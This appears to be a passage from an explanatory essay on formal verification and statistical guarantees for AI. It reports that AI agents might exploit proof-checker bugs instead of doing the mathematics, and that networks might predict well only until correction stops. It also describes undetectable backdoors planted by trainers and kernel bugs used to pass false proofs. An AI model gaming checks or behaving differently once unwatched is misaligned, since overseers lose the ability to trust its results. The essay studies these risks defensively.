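Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a more serious case, an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Both Lean and nanoda, a separate checker, accepted the disproof. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

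Leo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the cause in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A Lean user can define a new type of data by listing the ways to build it. A family tree, for example, could be a name and a list of smaller family trees. Here the new type appears inside the list type, so the kernel builds an auxiliary type to handle it. Some outer types have parameters that their contents never use. The kernel dropped these parameters from the auxiliary type and did not check them, so someone could put a meaningless expression there and prove a contradiction. Lean's normal interface catches such expressions, so the attack needed a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The fault was in the code, and the underlying logic was sound.

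Chris Bailey had written nanoda independently in another programming language, and it did check those parameters. But it had a different bug. When an expression extracted a component from a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. The false proof exploited both bugs by placing an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted where Lean never inspected it. Nanoda's bug was fixed a week before Lean's was reported, so only users with an old version were at risk. A third checker, lean4lean, also had Lean's bug because the relevant code was copied from Lean's kernel.

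The postmortem concludes that independent checking still works, because the attack needed two distinct bugs. This reasoning holds up well for accidental errors. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million. But the calculation doesn't apply to a proof designed to exploit both bugs. Kumar believes the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report on nanoda.

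The bug also affected comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people or programs that may be dishonest. Lean (2026) therefore urged anyone who handles such proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. The August release notes (Lean, 2026) list twelve changes to make the kernel safer. They describe five of these as fixes for soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of the five problems affected comparator.

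A flaw outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm used a bug in one of Lean's functions for cutting up text to make a nonsensical proof appear checked. The firm had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 for code review.

These discoveries raised the worry that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen any agent do this unless someone explicitly asked it to. Even so, Lean's developers set up a public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, which now compares 36 checkers.

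The site includes proofs known to be invalid, much as SoundnessBench includes planted errors. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* defines the natural numbers with a wrong rule for recursion, which computes a value for each number from the value for the previous one. A correct checker works out the right rule and compares the supplied rule with it, but a faulty checker may compare the supplied rule with itself and so accept any rule. Nanoda accepted this proof too until its developers fixed the checker.

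### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

No kernel can tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. In ordinary notation, its Lean example is

$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

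Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but its natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$ is a counterexample. People would soon notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Problem 728 in a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether there are infinitely many whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$, with $a$ and $b$ each at least a fixed small fraction $\epsilon$ of $n$, such that

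$$a!\,b! \text{ divides } n!\,(a+b-n)! \quad\text{and}\quad a + b > n + C\log n.$$

Here $a!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $a$, and $C$ is a positive constant. If $a = n$, both products equal $n!\,b!$, so the first condition always holds. The second only requires $b > C \log n$, which follows from $b \ge \epsilon n$ once $n$ is large. A checker would correctly accept this as a proof, although it can't be what Erdős wanted to know.

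Requiring $a$ and $b$ to be at most $(1-\epsilon)n$ removes the trivial solutions. In January 2026, AI systems produced a Lean proof of a version with this restriction. Like monster-barring, the restriction excludes awkward cases by changing the question, but here those cases made the question too easy, and excluding them leaves a harder theorem to prove. Someone still has to judge whether the new question is the one Erdős meant. The same difficulty arises in the theory of learned systems, where a 2026 project to formalise statistical learning theory in Lean found three goals with faulty formal statements.

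The formal statement may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 290 had Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a paper beside a successful Lean check could easily assume that the check covers the result in the title.

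The statement is easy to read if it is short and uses familiar definitions. In 2026, AI agents built on Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The people running the project wrote the goal themselves, in what Anthropic describes as a single line, so a reader can start with that line to see what the agents proved.

Other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the indivisible building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to read the statement take up about 5,600 lines, many of which describe the 26 groups that fit no general pattern. According to the Xena guide, no one is known to claim to have checked those definitions carefully, and the best evidence that they are right is that a proof exists.

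The proof is good evidence against some errors. If the code described one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and the proof would fail. But a list that included too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof cannot rule out that mistake.

### Vacuous truth

A statement about every case in a range is true if the range is empty. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The claim about the cylinder's diagonals in Cauchy's proof was true in this way, and a typing error can do the same to a specification for a neural network:

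*For every input $x$ with $0.6 \le x \le 0.4$, the network brakes.*

No number satisfies both limits, so the statement is true of every network, including one that never brakes. A sound verifier should certify the statement immediately.

Vacuous truth is harder to notice in a system that changes over time. For example, a train may be required to brake within two seconds whenever an alarm sounds. Model checking, which explores every state a mathematical model can reach, would confirm this requirement even for a model in which a wiring mistake prevents the alarm from ever sounding.

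Engineers detect vacuous results by strengthening the requirement until it should fail. In "whenever the alarm sounds, the train brakes within two seconds", they replace the braking condition with something impossible and run the model checker again. If the altered requirement still holds, the alarm never sounds and the original result was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which the alarm sounds, and an engineer can inspect it to see how the original requirement applies. The same test works for other parts of a requirement. If replacing a part with something stricter never changes the result, that part had no effect on the proof.

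IBM researchers who developed an early version of this check in 1997 reported that about a fifth of requirements typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, each such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the model of its surroundings or the requirement.

For a theorem in Lean, the corresponding check is to prove separately that at least one object satisfies all the hypotheses. This catches contradictory hypotheses, but it would not have helped with Erdős's question, whose conditions have infinitely many unintended solutions. A person has to check whether the cases that satisfy the conditions are the intended ones.

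### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped to find. It severely tested the methods of the mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after examining four things.

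The first was the statement. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. In ordinary notation, it is

$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}, \quad \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\ s \ne 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

The theorem itself excludes the negative even numbers and the point $s = 1$. The negative even numbers are long-known zeros that the hypothesis has never covered. The zeta function has no finite value at $s = 1$, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the statement leaves out that point.

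The statement was also older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it 16 months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit what Claude managed to prove. A new definition of a "safe" controller or a "robust" classifier rarely has this advantage, because the same people often write the definition and the proof. Whether the definition captures safety in the world is a separate question.

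Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The community wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in that file exactly. This comparison guards against code that redefines a familiar term and then proves something easier under the same name.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also checked which axioms Alpöge's proof relied on. A proof can declare its own conclusion as an axiom, and a kernel will still accept every step. Alpöge's proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

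Several kernels then checked the proof itself, working from an exported file of about 62 gigabytes. The file contained no executable code, so a malicious program in the original could not interfere with them. This mattered because the proof had been compiled with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions affected by the fault that Trail of Bits found. Sutherland records that nanoda accepted the file after 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads. A newer checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

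Breitner had created con-leche that summer in response to the kernel bugs. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent. This guarantee addresses errors in Lean's logic as well as in the code of its kernel. Con-leche still depends on a compiler and a processor, but someone who doubts these can compare its results with those of other checkers.

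An older version of con-leche did not support one of the types of data in the proof, so it reported this limitation without accepting or rejecting the proof. A newer version that supports the type accepted all 1,468,418 declarations. Anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the file and repeat the check.

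## Statistical bounds and rare inputs

For many tasks, such as separating abusive messages from harmless ones, nobody can write down the property that a proof would have to establish. Statistical learning theory gives a weaker guarantee that needs only labelled examples. The guarantee is an upper limit on how often a classifier will be wrong on new inputs.

### A bound from counting hypotheses

Suppose a developer has $n$ labelled examples and a finite set $H$ of candidate classifiers, called hypotheses. The training error $\hat R(h)$ is the share of these examples that hypothesis $h$ mislabels. The developer cannot directly measure the true error $R(h)$, which is the probability that $h$ mislabels a new example.

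If the developer fixes one hypothesis in advance, and the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error is misleadingly low:

$$\Pr\big[R(h) > \hat R(h) + t\big] \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

But training picks a hypothesis after looking at the examples, which favours lucky ones. If a million classifiers all guess at random between two labels, each has a true error of 50%, yet on 10,000 examples the luckiest will typically have a training error of about 47.6%. The union bound allows for this. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any hypothesis in $H$ is off by more than $t$ is at most $|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

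$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is a PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct". With a million hypotheses, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is $\sqrt{(13.8 + 4.6)/20{,}000}$, or about 3 percentage points. A classifier that mislabels 2% of its training examples therefore has a true error of at most about 5%, with 99% confidence. Since the bound covers all of $H$ at once, it holds however the developer chose the classifier from $H$.

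The number of hypotheses affects the margin only through its logarithm, so a billion of them would raise it to 3.6 percentage points. But a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, which gives a margin of about 3,300 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

### Bounds for language models

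The union bound above gives every hypothesis an equal share of $\delta$. The developer can instead give each one a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, as long as the weights add up to at most 1, and $\ln|H|$ then becomes $\ln(1/P(h))$. A natural choice is to favour hypotheses with short descriptions. If $h$ takes $b$ bits to write down, in a code where no description is the beginning of another, it can have weight $2^{-b}$, and the margin is

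$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to a learner that draws its hypothesis at random from a distribution $Q$. They replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, which measures how far $Q$ has moved from the original weights $P$. The two terms are equal when $Q$ puts all its probability on a single hypothesis $h$.

A full description of a language model is far too long for this to help, but a developer who adapts an existing model only has to describe the change. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) did this in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* for models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They adapted five such judges, with up to eight billion parameters, to four sets of labelled examples. With LoRA, a standard method of adaptation, every bound was vacuous. On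 the largest set, which has 300,567 examples, the LoRA changes took at least 0.8 million bits to describe, and the formula above then gives a margin of about 96 points. Their own method can describe a change in as few as 80 bits, for which the margin is about 1 point. On the same set, it gave upper bounds on the true error of 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge, with 95% confidence. The measured error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than with LoRA.

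A simpler way to get a bound is to keep some examples out of training and test the finished judge on them. There is then only one judge to check, so $\ln|H|$ is zero. For the smallest set, which has 792 examples, holding back half gives a margin of about 6 points, while an 80-bit change trained on all of them gives about 19. The PAC-Bayes approach lets the developer train on every example, which matters when labelled safety data are scarce, but by this simple formula its bound is looser here.

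In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained bounds for a four-billion-parameter model trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They first trained a teacher model without limiting the length of its description, then trained a highly compressed student model to imitate it. In four domains, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee covers only one of the two models, here the weaker student.

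### Data from somewhere else

All these bounds assume that the examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. For the judges, Lamb and colleagues explain that the model being judged, its settings, its system prompt and the mixture of user prompts must all stay fixed. A developer who edits the system prompt needs a new certificate. An attacker who invents a new style of prompt also breaks the assumption, possibly without anyone noticing. Zhu and colleagues can bound accuracy in a new domain only if they have labelled examples from it. These examples make the problem easier because the student did not depend on them, so the length of its description no longer matters.

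Independence can fail even when the distribution stays the same. Suppose the 10,000 examples are 100 nearly identical frames from each of 100 videos. The effective number of examples is then closer to 100, and the margin for a million hypotheses is about 30 points instead of 3. AI agents also produce dependent data, since each step of a task depends on the steps before it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists bounds from such data as an open problem.

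The bounds for adapted models also require that the original model did not depend on the examples used for certification. Lamb and colleagues state this condition, but a user may be unable to check it because the examples are public and could have been in the original model's training data.

*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalises a large part of learning theory in Lean. The formalisation required assumptions that textbooks routinely leave out, such as measurability, which ensures that an event has a probability. These are hidden lemmas in Lakatos's sense, but they seldom cause trouble in practice. Deployment does routinely violate the same-distribution assumption, which every textbook states.

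### One input in a billion

Even when every assumption holds, the bound applies to an average. Suppose a model does something disastrous on a single input that has probability one in a billion. Repairing the fault lowers the true error by $10^{-9}$, which is negligible compared with a margin of 0.03. The chance that 10,000 random examples include the input is about one in 100,000, so the repair will almost certainly leave the training error unchanged. Yet a service that answers a billion queries a day would receive that input about once a day.

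Testing a finished model has a similar limit. If it fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it passes $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. This stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about $3/n$, because $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. So if a model passes 10,000 trials, the developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

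Language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. After 10,000 random answers to each, 74.0% had produced at least one. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and some of the increase could come from its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that produced only harmless answers would still have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 answers.

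### Faults that no efficient test can find

Random tests can miss rare faults by chance, and a dishonest developer can also hide one on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier to approve or reject loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

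The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. Someone without the key who can only submit inputs cannot efficiently find even one input on which the classifier differs from the version without the backdoor. For some training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and training data.

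This second result also limits robustness certificates. If someone could plant a backdoor of this stronger kind in classifiers from a training method that always produces robust ones, every input to a backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example, so a sound verifier could not certify that classifier. An efficient, sound verifier that regularly certified the honest classifiers could then be used to detect the backdoors, which contradicts their undetectability. Any such verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest classifiers too. Existing certificates remain valid, but some robust classifiers may be impossible to certify in practice.

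Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can remove a backdoor without the user having to find it, but only if the user knows how large the attacker's changes to the inputs are.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that removal is possible when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Suppose that they follow a linear function $f$, for which

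$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r).$$

To evaluate a suspicious input $x$, the user picks a random $r$, asks the model for its answers at $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracts the second from the first. Each query looks like an ordinary random input, on which the model is usually right, and the model never receives the input the attacker prepared. Repeating this with other values of $r$ guards against occasional errors. The method needs no access to the weights, and its proof relies on a property of the task, so a dishonest trainer cannot undermine it. But there is little reason to expect that the harmfulness of a piece of text follows a linear function, or any of the other types of function the paper covers.

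Attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data are more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that such an attack works only if the training procedure learns the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule by running the same procedure. But the defender must first get those examples, and the theorem does not help with discovering that a backdoor exists.

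### Conformal prediction

Another way to handle errors is to have the system return a set of possible answers that usually includes the right one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, turns any trained model into such a system. The developer sets aside $n$ labelled examples and gives each a score for how badly the model did on it, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. Let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. For a new input $x$, the system returns the set $C(x)$ of all labels whose score would be at most $q$. The guarantee is

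$$\Pr\big[\,y \in C(x)\,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $y$ is the correct label.

The proof assumes only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack. Under this assumption, the new example's score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n + 1$ scores, so it is among the lowest $k$ with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. With 99 old examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90 and the set includes the correct label at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets.

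The 90% is an average over inputs. If one group makes up nine-tenths of patients, the sets could include the right diagnosis for 95% of that group and 45% of the other patients, and the overall figure would still be 90%. It is also an average over possible choices of the 99 examples. For one particular choice, the true figure typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

A doctor would prefer a guarantee for the patient in the room. When inputs vary continuously, nobody can provide one without further assumptions, because no earlier patient is exactly like this one. Researchers proved that if a method predicts a number and guarantees 90% coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution, its intervals must have infinite average length for almost every input. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, later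 considered a weaker guarantee, which must hold within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A crude method achieves this by keeping the overall miss rate to at most $\alpha\delta$, so that even if every miss falls in one such group, the miss rate there is at most $\alpha$. They proved that no method can do much better without assumptions about the distribution. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group as small as 1% of patients, the intervals must be about as wide as those with 99.9% coverage overall. For groups of one in a billion, the crude method would need about ten billion examples.

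The theorem covers all possible groups. A developer who names a few groups in advance, such as patients over 80, can calibrate each one separately and get a valid 90% guarantee for each, if there are enough examples. The same method works for rare diseases that someone has anticipated.

### Conformal prediction when the data change

Exchangeability fails when the population changes. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas, 2019) restores the guarantee by giving more weight to examples that have become more common. If the ratio of elderly to younger patients is twice as high at a new hospital, each elderly patient in the old data counts twice as much as each younger one. The theorem assumes that the developer knows these ratios and that the same symptoms still point to the same diseases. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), by the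 same four researchers, drops both assumptions and proves that coverage falls by at most an amount that depends on how far the data are from exchangeable. Users can reduce this amount by giving recent examples more weight, but they usually cannot calculate it.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, assume nothing about the data. Their method adjusts the target after each prediction:

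$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next set larger. Since $\alpha_t$ can never leave the range from $-\gamma$ to $1 + \gamma$, the misses cannot stay out of line for long, and after $T$ predictions their average rate is within about $1/(\gamma T)$ of $\alpha$. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and 10,000 predictions, this is one percentage point.

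The result holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that an attacker chooses. But the system must be told the right answer after every prediction, and the average is now over time, so all the misses can fall on the days that matter most. A useless system could also meet the target by returning every possible label nine times out of ten and none the tenth time.

### Estimating very small probabilities

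Other methods might detect failure rates too low for sampling to reveal, such as one in a billion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) pose the problem of estimating the probability of an output too rare to appear in a sample, given a model and an exact description of its input distribution. They suggest using a distribution wide enough to include any input the model might meet in deployment. This would also help when the data change. If every input is at least a millionth as likely in the test distribution as in deployment, a failure rate of $10^{-12}$ in the test guarantees a rate of at most $10^{-6}$ in deployment.

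The experiments used language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate the probability of a particular next token, which was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ as measured with 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then reweights the results to correct for that bias. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's activations and calculates how much of it lies in the region that produces the token. Both methods were more accurate than random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

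The second approach can work without finding an input that produces the rare output, an advantage that these tests do not show. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible. Importance sampling fails here because it needs such an input, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Under the stronger theorem on backdoors, however, any efficient estimator must still give practically indistinguishable estimates for clean and backdoored models.

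Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the methods on the same models and tokens and found the ranking less clear. The original comparison had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real user would not know. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high. Their method breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones, much as $10^{-9}$ is nine successive chances of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was the most accurate for two of the three models and roughly tied for the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the older extrapolation method scored best because it errs on the high side. Overestimates may be the better kind of error for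 a safety audit. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues, which extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a sample, were too low 34% of the time when predicting the single most dangerous query.

Angell and colleagues used only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ that a full-sized chat model would give a harmful answer to a fixed request. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is poor evidence about another.

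*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no samples. It starts from a mathematical description of the input distribution and calculates approximately how each layer transforms it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Its typical error was below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, 100 times smaller than that many samples could detect. The paper also proves that, for wide enough networks, the method reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. Both the proof and these tests concern networks with random weights. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation ignores, and the researchers expect that handling it will require information about the training process.

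None of these methods yet gives a guarantee for a trained language model. They produce estimates, which researchers have checked mainly in cases where they could compute the right answer by brute force.

### Learning without a distribution

Another approach is to drop probabilities and prove a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of inputs. Littlestone (1988) analysed a simple procedure for this in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. The learner starts with a finite set of hypotheses, one of which is always right, and answers each question by majority vote. After each mistake, it discards the hypotheses that were wrong, which are at least half of those remaining. With a million hypotheses, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however rare or hostile the inputs are.

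If a single mistake could be a disaster, 19 is too many, and the theorem doesn't specify when they will occur. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) therefore lets the learner ask for help. The learner answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, so it never makes a mistake. Each request for help eliminates at least one hypothesis, but possibly only one, so a million hypotheses could require 999,999 requests. Both procedures need the correct rule to be in the set from the start. The PAC bound on the chosen hypothesis's error holds even if every hypothesis in the set is bad.

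## Bayesian guarantees that assume the truth is among the hypotheses

Littlestone's majority vote discards a hypothesis after a single mistake, so it can discard the correct one if that hypothesis gives only probabilities, as a weather forecast does. A Bayesian predictor keeps every hypothesis and adjusts the weight of each. Its error bound, like that of the majority vote, holds for any sequence of observations but is useful only if the truth is among the hypotheses.

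### A limit on total error

Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a probability $h(x_{1:t})$ to every possible sequence of observations $x_1, \dots, x_t$. Before seeing any data, the predictor gives each hypothesis a prior weight $w_h$, with the weights adding up to 1. It then predicts with the weighted average

$$\xi(x_{1:t}) = \sum_h w_h\,h(x_{1:t}).$$

As data arrive, hypotheses that gave a high probability to what happened gain weight, and the others lose it. Statisticians call the updated weights posterior weights.

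If the predictor gave probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred, its log loss is $\ln(1/q)$. Over a whole sequence, the losses add up to $\ln(1/\xi(x_{1:t}))$. Let $\mu$ be the true hypothesis and $w$ its prior weight. The sum above contains the term $w\,\mu(x_{1:t})$ and no negative terms, so

$$\xi(x_{1:t}) \ge w\,\mu(x_{1:t}), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \ln\frac{1}{\xi(x_{1:t})} \le \ln\frac{1}{\mu(x_{1:t})} + \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

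The predictor's total loss is thus at most $\ln(1/w)$ more than that of someone who knew the truth from the start. Unlike a PAC bound, this bound doesn't require independent examples from one distribution.

Suppose the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down and has prior weight $2^{-100}$. The total excess loss is then at most 100 bits over all time. The average over a billion predictions is at most one ten-millionth of a bit per prediction.

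The inequality holds for any hypothesis in the set, true or false. But if the truth is missing, the bound only compares the predictor with the best hypothesis in the set, which may still predict badly. Suppose a sequence alternates between heads and tails, and a predictor considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or that it does so 40% of the time. The predictor will lose about one bit per toss forever, whereas someone who knew the pattern would lose nothing. Realizability is the assumption that the truth has positive prior weight.

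One way to satisfy the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses is to make the set of hypotheses very large. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, suggest a set based on all computer programs, which they consider large enough to make the assumption harmless. But a larger set usually gives the truth less weight, makes the average over hypotheses intractable to compute, and includes more false hypotheses.

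### Errors at the worst moment

The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose opening a valve is sure to cause an explosion, and the predictor assigns this a probability of one in a million. If someone opens the valve, the excess loss is about 20 bits. A bound of 100 bits therefore allows five such errors, and all of them could come after years of excellent predictions. If nobody opens the valve, the predictor incurs no loss and its estimate can stay wrong indefinitely.

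Past accuracy is no protection against a false hypothesis $\nu$ that agrees with the truth until some later moment. Until then, both give the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of their weights cannot change:

$$\frac{w(\nu \mid x_{1:t})}{w(\mu \mid x_{1:t})} = \frac{w_\nu}{w_\mu}.$$

If $\nu$ is the truth with a 20-bit exception added, it has about a millionth of the truth's weight and hardly affects the average. But if $\nu$ takes 90 bits to write down and the truth takes 100, $\nu$ has 1,024 times the truth's weight until their predictions differ, however much data the predictor has seen. When they first differ, the predictor follows $\nu$ almost entirely. This mistake adds about 10 bits to its log loss, well within the bound. The danger therefore depends on whether the prior favours any misleading hypotheses over the truth.

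### Hostile hypotheses in simple priors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, favours hypotheses that predict accurately only until an important decision. This prior includes every computer program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Mark Xu notes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, are very simple but can produce very rich behaviour. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe and work out that people elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior. They could then make their program predict accurately until a decision they wanted to influence.

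Whether this would work depends on the relative lengths of programs that nobody knows how to write. A program for the truth has to specify our laws of physics and then pick out the sensor whose readings the predictor sees, and picking out the sensor may take up most of the program's length. The simulated beings can write their predictions somewhere that is easy to specify, and they need only imitate sensors that matter for important decisions. Critics reply that the beings would not know where anyone was going to read their output, and would waste most of their effort on wrong guesses.

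Another objection to the literal version of the argument is that no program can compute the universal prior. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a program therefore could not, strictly speaking, use the prior or simulate anyone who did. A real predictor would have to use a computable approximation, which such beings might be able to simulate, but an approximation that favours fast programs would penalise programs that simulate universes.

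A more philosophical objection is that the calculation is right but does not describe an attack. If correct reasoning makes it highly probable that we are in a simulation whose owners intend to interfere, then we should believe that too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains this view, which its author once held and has partly abandoned. The objection is a weak defence of a safety guarantee, because a prediction can be well reasoned and still lead the people who follow it into disaster.

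The problem can also arise without simulated universes. *Notes on Learning the Prior* considers a neural network that has learned to pursue some simple goal and predicts well only because doing so serves that goal. Such a network might stop predicting well once it expected no further correction. Whether training favours such networks is an open question. The Bayesian bound would hold whether or not it does, so the bound is not evidence against them.

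### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

Several proposals guard against a misleading hypothesis outweighing the truth by having the system also consider hypotheses with less weight. They rely on a lower bound on the truth's posterior weight. If the data come from $\mu$, and $\mu$ has prior weight $w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior weight never falls below $\delta w$. The proof treats the reciprocal of the posterior weight as a share price that starts at $1/w$ and never rises on average. If the price had more than a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/(\delta w)$, buying at the start and selling at that price would give an expected profit, which is impossible.

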